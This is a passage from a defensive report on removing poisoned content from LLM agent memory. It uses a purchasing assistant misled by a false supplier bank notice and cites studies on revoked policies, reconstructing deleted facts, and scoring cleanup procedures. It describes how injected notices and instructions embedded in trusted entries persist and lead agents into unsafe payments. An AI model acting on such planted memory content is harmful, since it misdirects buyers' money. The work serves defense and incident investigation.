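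### Why deleted text comes back

Removal is the step most likely to remain incomplete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that, after a cleanup, contamination can return through summaries, indexes and copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that a rollback is complete only for the copies and derived items the operator has found.

Marking a record as invalid may not be enough. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and the stricter one that replaced it, then asked an ordinary question. Two returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received the text of each policy but not the mark showing that one was revoked. The purchasing assistant's software should therefore check that mark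 each time it reads a record, and withhold invalid records from the model.

A deleted fact can also survive in pieces stored separately. One note might record that the supplier "changed banks on Monday" and another the new account number without the supplier's name. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that agents could still reconstruct deleted information from such pieces. Deleting everything derived from the original prevented this, provided the system had recorded every link between them. A filter that blocks the exact deleted text from being saved again also helps, but it doesn't remove what is already stored.

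*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven cleanup procedures on a memory containing 30 malicious entries. The test scores each procedure by

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER measures how much of the bad content it removes, UR how much useful content it keeps, and RR how well it prevents the bad content from returning. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low, so doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score 0. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. It failed on instructions embedded in otherwise genuine entries from trusted sources, as did every automatic procedure that didn't destroy the genuine content too. The wiki page with the copied account number is a similar case, and a person has to edit it.

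Removing a whole source can damage search. Many indexes use soft deletion, which hides entries but leaves them in the network of links that searches follow. *Beyond Private Training* (2026) found that this did little harm when the deletions were scattered at random. When they were concentrated in one region, as they would be for a single topic or source, searches missed many of the passages they should have found. Rebuilding the whole index kept recall, the share of the right passages that a search finds, at 97% or more. Removing years of notices from a compromised supplier might justify a rebuild, but removing one false notice doesn't.

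### What fails if a record is missing

Each gap in the records would have stopped the investigation at a different point:

| Missing record | What staff could not do |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model read | Hide one notice at a time and rerun the answer, or prove what the notice contained if the attacker deletes it |
| Passage and document identifiers | Find the other 37 answers |
| Source and time of arrival | Find the false price from the same account, or choose a snapshot from before the attack |
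| Index version | Check what other questions would have returned on Tuesday |
| Model and prompt version | Tell whether a different answer on the rerun comes from the hidden notice or from a new model |
| Actions | Link the answers to the five payments |
| Origin of each saved note | Find notes that repeat the falsehood in other words |

Staff can partly work around some gaps. Without the identifiers, they could search the answers for the false account number and find the 22 that repeated it. But they would miss an answer such as "this supplier's bank details changed on Monday, see the latest notice", which could send a buyer to the same account. To be sure of reaching everyone, they would have to warn every buyer who had used the assistant since Monday morning.
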